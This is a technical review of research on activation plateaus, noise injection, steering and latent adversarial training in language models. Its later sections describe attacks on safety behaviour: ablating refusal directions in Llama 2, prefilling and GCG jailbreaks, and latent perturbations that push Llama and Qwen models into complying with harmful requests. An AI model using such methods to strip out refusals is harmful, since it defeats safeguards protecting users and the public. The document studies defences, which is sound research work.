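In a comment on the GPT-2 report, Lawrence Chan argued that plateaus should exist even without superposition. A model that predicts well has to give similar outputs for similar inputs, even though their activations differ slightly. If the model also reads information along particular directions, most random perturbations will be nearly perpendicular to those directions and have little effect. Heimersheim agreed that the results do not show whether superposition is present, but replied that Chan's account does not explain how the network achieves this stability. Purely linear reading would also give p = 2, so the later result requires some nonlinearity. A threshold would be enough, and a network can have thresholds without superposition.

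The softmax, which turns logits into probabilities, could create a plateau by itself, because once one token has nearly all the probability, even a sizeable change in the logits hardly alters the distribution. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) found step-like KL curves even when activations were perturbed just before the logits, where no later layer could correct anything. The paper therefore relied on distances between late-layer activations. Plateaus appear in these distances too, although the curves rise gently at the start instead of being completely flat. The softmax can therefore exaggerate a plateau but does not account for all of it.

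Normalisation could also contribute, but the evidence suggests it isn't the main cause of the plateaus. On a straight line between two equally long activations at right angles, the direction changes fastest at the midpoint, where the activation is only 71% as long. A randomly initialised network has the same geometry but no sharp jump, and plateaus also appear when activations are rotated at constant norm. A version of GPT-2 Large fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm has nearly the same plateaus as the original.

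The plateaus appear to come mostly from the MLPs. In GPT-2 Large, holding the MLP outputs constant during the interpolation removes the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs constant has little effect. Saturation of the attention softmax, though possible in principle, does not seem to be the main cause. Each additional layer between the perturbation and the measurement flattens the plateau and sharpens its edge. The MLPs' sensitivity, measured by the size of their Jacobians, peaks at that edge. The plateau therefore seems to come from many small corrections in successive downstream layers.

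Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also consider that these corrections may not depend on feature directions at all. Real activations may lie on a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the residual stream, and later layers may return slightly perturbed activations to it.

### Real and artificial activations

If an activation were just a sum of independent features, researchers could assemble new activations with the same plateaus. Giglemiani and colleagues tried this in GPT-2 Small. They used a sparse autoencoder to split real activations into features, then replaced each active feature with one that occurs about as often. In a more careful version, they also kept the cosine similarities between the strongest feature and the others roughly the same.

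They then perturbed 1,000 activations of each kind towards random points and recorded when the final-layer activation had moved by a set distance. Real activations had the widest plateaus, the simple composites had the narrowest, and the careful composites had plateaus about as wide as those of random points. Errors in the autoencoder's reconstructions explained little of the difference. Either the way features combine affects the plateau, or the autoencoder's features are not quite the ones the network uses.

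Careful composites gave results closer to those for real activations than simple composites did. The steepest change came after an average of 43.5 steps towards careful composites, 41.1 towards real activations, 49.6 towards simple composites and 52.5 towards random points. These directions all involve subtracting the original activation, so Lee and Heimersheim's objection applies to them too.

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, found a similar difference between real and artificial activations in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They drew circles through pairs of activations and measured how much a block of layers stretched each part of the circle. A strongly stretched zone usually separated two real activations, acting as a barrier between their basins. Artificial activations with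 the same mean and covariance as the real ones generally shared one basin.

This picture also helps explain how steering works. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, Finlayson and colleagues found two basins along the refusal direction, one for activations from refusals and one for activations from compliant replies. Moving an activation into the refusal basin at a single token position was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request. They also adjusted the steering strength for each activation so that the activation would land in the desired basin. For steering from English to Chinese, this produced 19% fewer non-Chinese tokens and 4% more Chinese tokens than a fixed strength.

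### Why random noise overstates insensitivity

Random noise is a weak test of whether a model resists steering. Lee and Heimersheim found that isotropic noise, which favours no direction, had less effect than any other kind of perturbation they compared. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that 86 to 94% of a random perturbation, measured by squared length, falls in directions that have no first-order effect on the output. The rest causes scattered changes across the vocabulary, while a steering vector shifts many tokens consistently towards a trait. Noise can therefore have little effect on an ordinary model even when it has the same length as a steering vector that changes the model's behaviour, so a model trained under random perturbations needs a stricter test than the same kind of noise.

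Networks also damp steering vectors. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) followed injected steering vectors through later layers and reported that the component along the injected direction decayed exponentially, while the cosine between the perturbed and unperturbed streams returned towards 1. The cosine alone would be weak evidence of correction, because it also rises when both streams grow and the perturbation stays the same size. The decay of the component is better evidence. But a vector can fade from the stream after it has already changed other features in earlier layers, so its effect on behaviour has to be measured separately.

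An experimenter can find the edge of the plateau by increasing the strength of a re-derived steering vector until behaviour changes. They can do this before and after training and compare the two strengths as fractions of the activation norm. Suppose the original model's behaviour changes at 20% of the norm and the trained model's at 30%. A single test at 25% would suggest that training had made the model immune to steering, while a single test at 10% or 40% might show no difference between the models.

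## Noise on embeddings and latent codes makes activations grow

Steering strengths have to be compared as fractions of the activation norm because training can change the norm. A perturbation of fixed size is relatively smaller when activations are larger, so training a network to work under such perturbations can make its activations grow. Researchers foresaw this in 2016, when they began to train text classifiers on perturbed word embeddings.

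### A loophole in bounded perturbations

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, trained recurrent networks on tasks such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. Words are discrete and can't change by a small amount, so they perturbed the embeddings instead. For each text they computed g, the gradient of the log-probability of the correct label with respect to the embeddings, and added

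r = −ε g / ‖g‖

To first order, this is the most harmful vector of length ε. The number ε is the perturbation budget.

Miyato and colleagues saw that a model could make these perturbations insignificant simply by learning embeddings with a very large norm. To rule this out, they normalised the embeddings:

v̄ₖ = (vₖ − E(v)) / √Var(v)

Here vₖ is the embedding of word k, and E(v) and Var(v) are the mean and variance of each embedding entry over the vocabulary, weighted by word frequency. Because the experiments used this remedy, their results can't show how far the embeddings would otherwise have grown.

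Training with perturbations still helped when the scale was fixed. One variant, which needs no labels, looks for the perturbation that most changes the predicted probabilities. It reduced the error rate on IMDB film reviews from 7.39% to 5.91%. Random perturbations worked less well than every adversarial method. Miyato and colleagues attribute this to random vectors being nearly perpendicular to the gradient.

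### How far the activations should grow

A network with two weights is enough to calculate the effect. Let the input x have variance 1, let n be noise with mean zero and variance s² added to the hidden unit, and let the correct output be x itself:

y = w₂(w₁x + n)

Setting w₁ = c and w₂ = 1/c gives y = x + n/c. The signal comes through unchanged for every c, while the variance of the noise in the output is s²/c². Weight decay, a standard training penalty on squared weights, makes a large c expensive. If its coefficient is k, the total cost is

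s²/c² + k(c² + 1/c²)

Setting the derivative with respect to c² to zero gives the minimum:

c² = √(1 + s²/k)

Without noise, the best c is 1. With noise of variance 1, it depends on the weight decay as follows.

| Weight decay k | Best c | Noise variance in the output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.19 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 1.82 | 0.30 |
| 0.01 | 3.17 | 0.10 |
| 0.0001 | 10.0 | 0.01 |
| 0 | No limit | Approaches 0 |

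When k is small, c grows with the square root of the noise's standard deviation. Quadrupling the standard deviation therefore only doubles the activation, so the noise becomes twice as large relative to it. Weight decay limits how much a network can reduce the relative size of the noise by increasing its activations.

The derivative of the output with respect to the hidden unit is 1/c, so the network becomes less sensitive to a perturbation of fixed length, but its sensitivity to a perturbation of, say, 10% of the activation stays the same.

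The same method works in larger networks. Shekhovtsov and Flach (2018), in *Stochastic Normalizations as Bayesian Learning*, considered networks with ReLU units, which pass positive values on and set negative ones to zero. Multiplying one layer's weights and biases by γ and dividing the next layer's weights by γ leaves the output unchanged, but makes any noise injected between the two layers γ times weaker. They point out that a network could completely suppress fixed noise this way. If the noise comes after a normalisation layer, the average signal-to-noise ratio stays fixed.

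### Noise before a normalisation layer

Normalisation after the noise has the opposite effect. It divides the activations by their own size, so later weights don't have to shrink to compensate for the growth.

In *Walking Noise*, Borras, Klein and Fröning (2022) trained the small image classifier LeNet-5 with Gaussian noise added after one layer at a time. They let the weights grow freely in some networks and clamped them between −1 and 1 in others. Some networks had batch normalisation, which rescales activations by their mean and variance over a batch of examples. With batch normalisation, the free weights were on average 13 to 51 times as large as the clamped ones, depending on the layer, and the networks with free weights tolerated more noise. Without it, the ratio was 0.6 to 1.7, and clamping made almost no difference to noise tolerance.

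Noise may not have caused all of that growth. When a normalisation layer follows a layer of weights, the output does not depend on the length of a weight vector, so every gradient step is perpendicular to that vector and tends to lengthen it. Shekhovtsov and Flach describe this effect in networks without added noise. The ratios from Borras and colleagues compare free with clamped weights, both trained under noise, so they can't separate the effect of noise from that of normalisation. The free networks' higher tolerance shows that larger weights helped against the noise.

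The effect of a perturbation to a transformer's residual stream likewise depends on its size relative to the activation, because each layer normalises the stream before reading it. A perturbation of length 6 is 6% as long as an activation of length 100. If training lengthens the activation to 150 without changing its direction, the same perturbation is only 4% as long. If the perturbation is perpendicular to the activation, it then turns the next layer's input by 2.3° instead of 3.4°.

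If only the transformer layers before the perturbation write larger vectors, the contributions of later layers become relatively smaller. To keep the old balance, the later layers must also write larger vectors, but any weight decay on their output matrices penalizes this.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) describes a case where normalisation limited a steering vector in an ordinary model. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, vectors trained to improve reasoning worked less well at layers 23 and 24 than at neighbouring layers. Inserting the layer-24 vector after layer 25's input normalisation, instead of before it, closed the performance gap with layer 25. Dilution would explain this, but so would the normalisation layer's learned scales, which can weaken particular entries of the vector.

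### Flatter later layers

A network can also withstand noise by making its later layers respond less. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, derived what noise on the activations adds to the expected loss. Suppose each entry of an activation receives independent noise with mean zero and variance σ². In a series expansion of the loss around the clean output, the first-order term averages to zero, which leaves

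expected extra loss ≈ ½ σ² Tr(JᵀHJ)

J is the Jacobian from the noisy layer to the output, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the output. Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a squared-error loss of ½(target − output)², H is the identity matrix, and the penalty becomes ½σ² times the sum of the squared entries of J. If several layers receive noise, their penalties add up.

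The approximation held up fairly well in experiments. In networks with 256 neurons per layer, this term was larger than all the higher-order terms combined, both at initialisation and during the first 100 training steps. Training with the penalty instead of the noise also gave similar test losses.

Dilution lowers the penalty, because J shrinks as the activations grow. But J can also shrink while the activations stay the same size. In the two-weight network, holding w₁ at 1 gives an expected squared error of

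(1 − w₂)² + w₂²s²

This error is smallest at w₂ = 1/(1 + s²). For s² = 1, the best w₂ is 0.5 and the error is 0.5, half from noise and half from lost signal. With a single hidden unit, a flatter response therefore adds a lot of error through lost signal. A wide network can avoid much of this error by becoming insensitive along directions that carry little information. Classifiers can also become less sensitive by making more certain predictions, because this shrinks H.

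The squared-error penalty depends on the sum of the squared singular values of J, so one direction with a singular value of 10 adds as much to the penalty as 100 directions with singular values of 1. Training with random noise may therefore leave a model with one highly sensitive direction if that helps with the task.

Levi, Bloch and colleagues (2022), in *Noise Injection as a Probe of Deep Learning Dynamics*, gave networks a direct way to turn the noise down. They added a node that outputs random numbers and connected it to a layer through trainable weights. In a linear network with one unit per layer, and leaving out smaller random terms, each training step changes the noise weight u to

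u(1 − ηw²σ²)

where η is the learning rate, w the next layer's weight and σ² the noise variance. With η = 0.1 and w = σ² = 1, the noise weight shrinks by 10% per step and is down to 12% of its initial value after 20 steps.

The network's behavior depended on the strength of the noise. With very weak noise, the noise weights drifted at random, and with somewhat stronger noise they decayed exponentially. Once ηw²σ² exceeds 2, each step overshoots zero by so much that the noise weight grows. In one range of noise strengths, the next layer's weight then shrank quickly enough to stop this growth, after which the noise weight decayed and learning resumed. Still stronger noise made training fail. A small network trained on images of clothing showed the same four phases.

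The noise weights also shrank when Levi and colleagues drew the random numbers once and reused them throughout training, even though the network could then have memorised them. But these weights carried only noise, so the network could shrink them without losing any signal. A perturbation of the residual stream reaches later layers through the same weights as the signal, so a network that becomes insensitive to the perturbation may also lose part of the signal.

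### Latent codes under noise

*How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model* (Meshchaninov, Shabalin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that shows growth and flattening together. A frozen GPT-2 turns texts into hidden states, and a trainable encoder turns those into vectors called latents. A decoder learns to recover the hidden states from the latents, and a diffusion model learns to produce new latents by gradually removing noise. During training, the decoder receives each latent with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ.

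The decoder loss favours larger latents, which make the decoder's task easier, while the diffusion loss favours smaller ones, because its squared error scales with their squared norm. If all the latents shrank to zero, the diffusion model would have nothing left to predict. Meshchaninov and colleagues report that the variance of the latents collapses towards zero without decoder noise, and that adding the noise makes it grow. The diffusion loss limits this growth much as weight decay does in the two-weight network.

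They scored the generated texts with Mauve, which measures how closely a collection of texts resembles real ones. Real texts score 100. The score rose from 0.6 at σ = 0.1 to 81.7 at σ = 1 and 89.1 at σ = 3, then fell to 0.4 at σ = 4. At σ = 4, the diffusion loss kept the latents from expanding enough, the decoder could no longer recover the hidden states, and the generated texts lost their variety.

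Up to that point, more noise also made the latent space smoother, as judged by the text the decoder produced from the average of two latents. How much the latents had to spread out depended on the decoder's loss. Cross-entropy requires the exact tokens, so it forces all latents apart. With squared error on the hidden states, two texts with similar hidden states can have similar latents, because the decoder can output the average of the two states and still have a low loss. In a direct comparison, squared error scored 81.7 on Mauve and cross-entropy scored 15.1.

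The same pressure acts on word embeddings. *Continuous diffusion for categorical data* (2022) trained embeddings together with a diffusion model under cross-entropy. This loss rewards pushing the embeddings as far apart as possible, so that noise is less likely to confuse one with another, and the method therefore always normalises them. According to *Distribution Matching Distillation for Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026), models of this kind fix the norm at 1 or at √d, where d is the number of entries in an embedding. This keeps the norms from vanishing or diverging, but different tokens can still get the same embedding.

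Butkus, Garzón Gupta and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*, used noise to close a related loophole. They penalized the size of an image classifier's weights so that it would use only the channels and layers it needed. The network could have avoided the penalty by shrinking the weights of a useful channel and amplifying its signal later. To prevent this, they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, which drowns out very weak signals.

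The noise works only if the network can't amplify signals without penalty before the noise is added. Butkus and colleagues therefore chose a normalisation that divides by one plus the mean activity. It turns a mean activity of 10 into 0.91 but leaves 0.01 at about 0.01, whereas RMSNorm would bring both signals to the same size. Weight decay limits amplification in the layers that the penalty doesn't cover. Butkus and colleagues justify these precautions by reasoning about the objective and did not measure how far the signals would have grown without them.

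### Growth with depth

In many language models, activations grow from layer to layer even without noise in training. Between layers 5 and 41 of GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, the norm of the residual stream rises by about 4.5% per layer, or almost fivefold in total. A vector that has 10% of the stream's norm at layer 5 and stays unchanged would have about 2% at layer 41. One proposed explanation is that each layer's input is normalised, so layers can't easily cancel old information exactly but can outweigh it by adding something larger. In some other models, the norm falls across some layers.

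This growth can make late layers look more robust than they are. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) added noise to the activations of OLMo-2 1B and measured how much noise a probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations, could tolerate. The typical size of an activation entry grew about eightfold from early to late layers. Late layers tolerated up to 14.7 times as much noise as early ones, but only 1.8 to 3.1 times as much when the noise was scaled to the size of the activations. With this scaling, tolerance no longer increased steadily from early to middle to late layers at 8 of 37 training checkpoints. Most of the apparent gain with depth therefore arose because the same noise is smaller relative to larger activations. The rest may come from differences in how the activations are spread across directions.

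### Budgets that grow with the activations

If the perturbation budget is a fraction of the embedding norm, growing the embeddings no longer makes the perturbation relatively smaller. In *Robust Multilingual Part-of-Speech Tagging via Adversarial Training*, Yasunaga, Kasai and Radev (2017) normalised their embeddings as Miyato and colleagues did and set the budget to ε = α√D, where D is the number of entries in the embeddings of the whole sentence. These embeddings typically have norm √D, so α is the relative size of the perturbation. The best α was 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the language.

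A relative budget can also replace normalisation. Wang, Gong and Liu (2019), in *Improving Neural Language Modeling via Adversarial Training*, perturbed the output embedding w of the correct word, whose dot product with the hidden state h gives that word's logit. The worst perturbation of length ε lowers the logit by ε‖h‖. They found it useful to set ε = α‖w‖, which makes the perturbed logit

w·h − α‖w‖‖h‖ = ‖w‖‖h‖(cos θ − α)

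where θ is the angle between w and h. Lengthening w scales the signal and the damage equally, so the perturbation does not become relatively smaller. A smaller angle does help. Scaling also proved useful with random noise: in an image classifier, *On the Importance of Gaussianizing Representations* (2025) obtained higher validation accuracy with noise scaled to each channel's activations than with unscaled noise.

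But networks can learn a different way to withstand noise that scales with their activations. *Removing the Feature Correlation Effect of Multiplicative Noise* (2018) notes that multiplicative noise, which multiplies each activation by a random number, adapts to the scale of the features. When Borras and colleagues trained networks with such noise and batch normalisation, some layers could take noise with a standard deviation of 10¹⁰ while the network lost at most 10 percentage points of accuracy. The activations had split into two clusters, one near zero and one at very large values. Multiplying zero by a random number leaves it at zero, so later layers could depend on which cluster a unit was in and ignore its exact value.

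Steering research now often uses strengths relative to activation size as well. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) multiplies each steering vector by the norm of the activation it changes, because a fixed strength could be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) steers with fixed coefficients but reports them relative to the typical size of the residual stream at the steered layer. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) scales steering strength to compare models of different sizes, since larger models have activations with larger norms.

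An activation's full norm is often far too large a unit for measuring perturbations. In the vision-language model that *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) steered, activations at layers 22 to 24 had mean norms of about 244 to 391, while the differences between emotional and neutral inputs had norms of only 33 to 59. A vector as long as the activation would have been about seven times as long as these differences and would probably have produced garbled text.

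### Dilution in latent adversarial training

*Same Question, Different Words* (2025) explains that latent adversarial training usually limits the L2 norm, or length, of the perturbation. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) perturbs the residual streams of models with up to 7 billion parameters. If the limit on these perturbations is a fixed length, the training rewards longer activations.

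No published work appears to compare a language model's activation norms before and after latent adversarial training. Dilution in these models has therefore not been shown, only inferred from the training objective and from experiments with noise. It might also be expected to be weaker than under random noise, because worst-case perturbations concentrate on the few directions that do the most harm, and later layers can become less sensitive along those directions without any change in the norm. Dilution would have to double the activation norm to halve a perturbation's effect.

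The measurement would only require running both models on the same prompts and recording the average norm at each layer. If the norm had risen from 100 to 110, a perturbation of length 6 would act like one of length about 5.5 in the original model, so dilution could explain only a small gain in robustness.

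## Latent adversarial training of Llama 2 and the concentration of refusal

Latent adversarial training (LAT) can increase the norm of activations and change how a network represents a behaviour. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) found that LAT concentrated refusal in fewer directions in Llama 2, although they had expected it to spread refusal over more.

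### The objective and the inner search

With f and g again as the parts of the network before and after the perturbed layer, LAT solves

min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over ‖dᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(xᵢ) + dᵢ), yᵢ) ]

Here xᵢ is a training prompt, yᵢ the desired reply, L the loss, and θ the weights of both f and g. The inner maximisation searches for a perturbation dᵢ, no longer than ε, that makes the desired reply as unlikely as possible. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights so that the model gives the desired reply despite the perturbation. θ includes the early layers, so training can change both the activation and how later layers respond to it.

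No formula gives the worst perturbation of a deep network, so researchers approximate it by projected gradient descent. The search starts from a short vector, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to it, and takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If the vector is now longer than ε, the search scales it back to length ε. With ε = 6, for example, it multiplies a vector of length 7.5 by 0.8. After several steps, training updates the weights with the perturbation held fixed. It then starts a new search for the next batch, so the model never gets one constant vector that it could learn to cancel.

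He, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* that eight search steps take about two-thirds of LAT's computation.

### What the early experiments measured

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues tried LAT on an image classifier, a text classifier and Llama-2-7B-chat. In the Llama model, they perturbed the residual stream at layer 4 of 32. They compared LAT with adversarial training on the inputs (for text, on the embeddings) and with random latent perturbations of the same norm.

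In the image classifier, LAT produced all the best trade-offs between accuracy on ordinary images and robustness to 18 kinds of attack not used in training. Its advantage in the text classifier was small. In Llama 2, the researchers had planted trojans, which are keywords that trigger a memorised nonsense sentence. LAT removed these better than embedding-space training on one dataset and worse on another. In some runs, all three methods (LAT, embedding-space training and random perturbations) made a trojan more entrenched.

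Casper and colleagues also clipped the perturbed activations to the range of the unperturbed activations in the batch, to keep the search out of irrelevant parts of the activation space. In some runs they replaced the plain bound with a normalised one, which allows larger changes to neurons whose activations vary more. Like the relative budgets used for word embeddings, the normalised bound grows with the activations, so a model gains nothing from diluting the perturbations with larger activations. The two bounds gave no clear difference in results, which is weak evidence that dilution doesn't explain LAT's benefits.

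According to the same work, the latent perturbations stood in for failures that developers can't foresee, such as trojans and new kinds of attack, and resistance to the perturbations themselves was not the goal. Its tests used inputs rather than latent perturbations. Later research has mostly judged LAT this way too. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) used LAT as a baseline and scored the models' answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

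Robustness to prompts is weak evidence that a model is insensitive to vectors added to its activations, because prompts can produce only some of the possible activations. A model can handle all of those activations well and still react strongly to a vector that no prompt would produce.

In *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019) directly attacked the hidden layers of image classifiers trained to resist worst-case changes to the image. They set the size of the attack at each layer in proportion to how far adversarial images moved the activations there. The later parts of the networks were less robust to these attacks than the whole networks were to adversarial images.

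Kumari and colleagues then fine-tuned the networks on adversarial images and latent perturbations together. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, accuracy on attacked images was 53.8%, compared with 47.1% after the same amount of ordinary adversarial training. Training with Gaussian noise in the hidden layer gave 47.0%, so random perturbations did not help. Most of the later parts of the networks also became more robust, which is direct evidence that LAT can reduce latent sensitivity, at least in image classifiers. Dilution cannot be the cause, because the training recomputed the attack size from the network's current activations.

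### Perturbations aimed at a harmful reply

In the version above, the inner search is untargeted, since it looks for any perturbation that makes the desired reply unlikely. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, introduced a targeted version for language models. Each harmful request x comes with a refusal c and a harmful reply r. The search minimises

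−log P(r | x, d) − log(1 − P(c | x, d))

which makes the harmful reply likely and the refusal unlikely. The weight update then minimises the same expression with r and c exchanged, while the perturbation stays in place. A further loss on harmless conversations, computed without any perturbation, preserves the model's general abilities.

The search and the weight update use different replies, so the search changes only the activations of the prompt's tokens. Sheshadri and colleagues got better results from perturbing several layers than from perturbing one. In the jailbreak experiments, they perturbed layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, with a separate bound for each, and optimised the four perturbations together.

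They combined this with refusal training and perturbations of the embeddings. The table shows how often two attacks succeeded against Llama-3-8B. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the start of the model's reply. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) searches for a string of tokens that elicits a harmful answer.

| Model | Prefilling | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.8% | 19.7% |
| Refusal training | 13.5% | 3.9% |
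| Refusal training with embedding and latent perturbations | 6.8% | 0.9% |

The comparison has no Llama 3 model trained with embedding perturbations alone, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the latent perturbations. The untargeted version did about as well or slightly worse against most attacks, but much worse against prefilling and GCG.

Sheshadri and colleagues hypothesise that LAT removes the circuitry behind unwanted behaviour, and say their results support this but do not confirm it. Their experiments on unlearning, which trains a model to lose particular knowledge, suggest that any removal was incomplete. When they retrained the unlearned models repeatedly on two examples of the forgotten material, the models trained with LAT recovered an average of 60% of the lost performance, compared with 75% for those trained without it.

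### The shape of refusal in three versions of Llama 2

Abbas and colleagues compared the internals of the original Llama-2-7B-chat with those of two versions fine-tuned with code from Casper and colleagues. One version was trained with worst-case perturbations of the text embeddings, and the other, the LAT model, with worst-case perturbations of the residual stream at layer 4.

They ran each model on 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions and recorded the activation at the last token. In two-dimensional plots of several layers, harmful and harmless activations appeared less well separated in the LAT model than in the others. This suggested that LAT had dispersed refusal as expected, but such plots can miss a separation along other directions.

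Next, they subtracted the harmless activation from the harmful one in each pair and applied singular value decomposition to the differences. This method finds perpendicular directions, called components, ranked by how much of the variance in the differences each explains.

| Model | First component | Second component | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 49.4% | 4.8% | 45.8% |
| Embedding-space training | 43.8% | 4.8% | 51.4% |
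| LAT | About 54% | About 20% | About 26% |

The LAT model's differences lay mostly in two directions. The first component already accounted for about half of the variance in the original model, so LAT strengthened an existing concentration, and most of the change was in the second component. Stable rank, a measure of how many directions a set of vectors effectively uses, barely reflects this change because it depends only on the first component. If the percentages are shares of the total squared length, the stable rank is one divided by the first share, which gives 2.0 for the original model, 2.3 after embedding-space training and 1.9 after LAT.

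Variance doesn't show whether a model uses a direction to refuse. The harmful instructions came from AdvBench, a set of requests for dangerous or illegal help, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday tasks. The two sets differ in topic and style as well as harmfulness, so topic and style may account for some of the variance.

### Ablation with each model's own vector and with borrowed ones

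To test whether the direction causes refusal, Abbas and colleagues computed a refusal vector for each model by difference in means at layer 14. They ablated it at every layer and token position while the model responded to 520 harmful requests, 420 from AdvBench and 100 written by GPT-4. They also exchanged vectors between models. The table gives the percentage of requests each model still refused.

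| Source of the ablated vector | Original model | Embedding-space training | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 20.4 | 38.1 | 16.9 |
| Original model | 20.4 | 24.0 | 25.8 |
| LAT model | 10.8 | 13.7 | 16.9 |

The LAT model refused least with its own vector ablated. Abbas and colleagues conclude that LAT made the model more vulnerable to this attack. The evidence for this is weak, because the two models differ by only 3.5 percentage points and their 95% confidence intervals overlap (16.9–23.9% for the original and 13.7–20.1% for LAT). A safer conclusion is that LAT gave no protection against an attacker who derives the vector from the trained model.

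When the same vector was ablated in both models, the LAT model refused more often than the original. The refusal rates were 25.8% against 20.4% with the original model's vector, and 16.9% against 10.8% with the LAT model's vector. LAT may therefore have made refusal slightly more robust to a given vector. But it also yielded a better attack vector, since the LAT vector was the most effective one in every model. This more than offset the added robustness when each model was attacked with its own vector, as the LAT model then refused 16.9% of the time and the original 20.4%.

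The embedding-trained model refused 38.1% of requests with its own re-derived vector ablated, but only 13.7% with the LAT vector ablated. Most of its apparent robustness therefore came from a poor estimate of the direction that matters for refusal. An experimenter who tests only a model's own vector can mistake a failed attack for a robust model. Testing vectors from related models as well takes little extra work and can reveal this error.

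### What this means for redundancy and relocation

Removing one direction eliminated at least as many refusals in the LAT model as in the original model. If LAT had made refusal redundant, most refusals should have remained. The LAT model still refused 17% of requests, and the enlarged second component might be responsible for some of those refusals. Ablating the first two components separately and then together would test this, but Abbas and colleagues removed only one direction at a time.

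There is also little support for the idea that LAT relocated refusal. The researchers repeated the attack at each layer, ablating a vector derived at that layer, and layer 14 was the most effective in all three models. Refusal had therefore not moved to a different depth. It had not moved to an entirely different direction at that depth either, because the original model's vector still reduced the LAT model's refusals to 26%. The comparison gives no refusal rates from before ablation, but chat models normally refuse nearly all requests of this kind. The LAT model's own vector reduced refusals further, which is compatible with a modest rotation. However, that vector also worked better in the original model, which suggests that LAT made an existing direction easier to estimate.

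The LAT model gave an unusually large number of invalid responses when the researchers ablated at layers 2 to 4, and this remains unexplained. Training had perturbed layer 4, which might explain the effect there, but it would not explain the effect at layers 2 and 3.

Abbas and colleagues attribute the concentration to a more comprehensive representation of refusal under perturbation. LAT's objective does not reward spreading refusal across directions, because it bounds only the perturbation's length and the worst-case perturbation can combine directions freely. Suppose the average harmful and harmless activations differ by 10 along one direction, or by 5 along each of four perpendicular directions. The distance between them is 10 in both cases, and a perturbation of length 10 can cancel it. LAT therefore rewards a larger difference, whichever directions it lies along. Training has to remove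 the existing refusal directions to reward refusal along additional ones. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) does this and uses LAT as a baseline.

The experiment covers one model, LAT at one layer and one method of ablation, so other models or versions of LAT might behave differently. LAT trained the model against added vectors of limited length at layer 4, whereas ablation removed a component of any size at every layer. Dilution and downstream correction along the removed direction do not protect against ablation, so the LAT model could have become more robust through either without the test revealing it. Adding worst-case vectors of a fixed length at layer 4 of all three models would show whether the LAT model did become more robust.

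### Layer-wise training under random perturbations

In *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested models under the kind of perturbation used to train them. They drew a random vector, rescaled its entries to match the mean and standard deviation of one layer's activation, and added it to that activation before the model generated each token of its reply.

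Matching the activation's mean and standard deviation makes each perturbation exactly as long as the activation, although Gu and colleagues describe the perturbations as small. If the two vectors are nearly perpendicular, as random vectors usually are, adding the perturbation rotates the activation by about 45°. In GPT-2 Small, activation plateaus ended at around 40°.

At the most vulnerable layer, the random vectors made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with 41% of 100 harmful requests, and vectors based on the gradient of a harmful reply raised this to 82%. For Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the figures were 45% and 74%. Another language model judged whether the answers were safe. In a separate check, it agreed with human labels 79% of the time, so small differences between these rates mean little.

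To make models more robust, Gu and colleagues developed layer-wise adversarial patch training (LAPT). They collected 4,862 cases in which a perturbation had turned a safe response into an unsafe one, and used 60% of them for training. LAPT adds a normalised random vector at the layer where the attack succeeded and trains the model to give its original safe response. Despite its name, it does not search for the worst vector. They trained for only 20 steps, then averaged the trained weights with the original ones, weighting the trained ones as heavily as they could, up to one half, without lowering accuracy on a common-sense reasoning test by more than 5 percentage points.

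The next table shows the success rate of the random attack on held-out cases, averaged over the most vulnerable layer and its neighbours.

| Model | Before | After | Weight given to trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B base | 32% | 18% | 0.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57% | 22% | 0.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B base | 42% | 23% | 0.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 29% | 9% | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B base | 40% | 19% | 0.2 |
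| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 35% | 28% | 0.1 |

The attack became less successful in all six models. The perturbation always has the same length as the activation it changes, so dilution by larger activations can't explain this. The improvement was smallest in the model where weight averaging kept only a tenth of the change from training, so the averaging may have limited it. The most vulnerable layer changed in every model, for example from layer 14 to layer 19 in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The results after training are for the new most vulnerable layers, so the improvement wasn't confined to the layers that were most vulnerable before.

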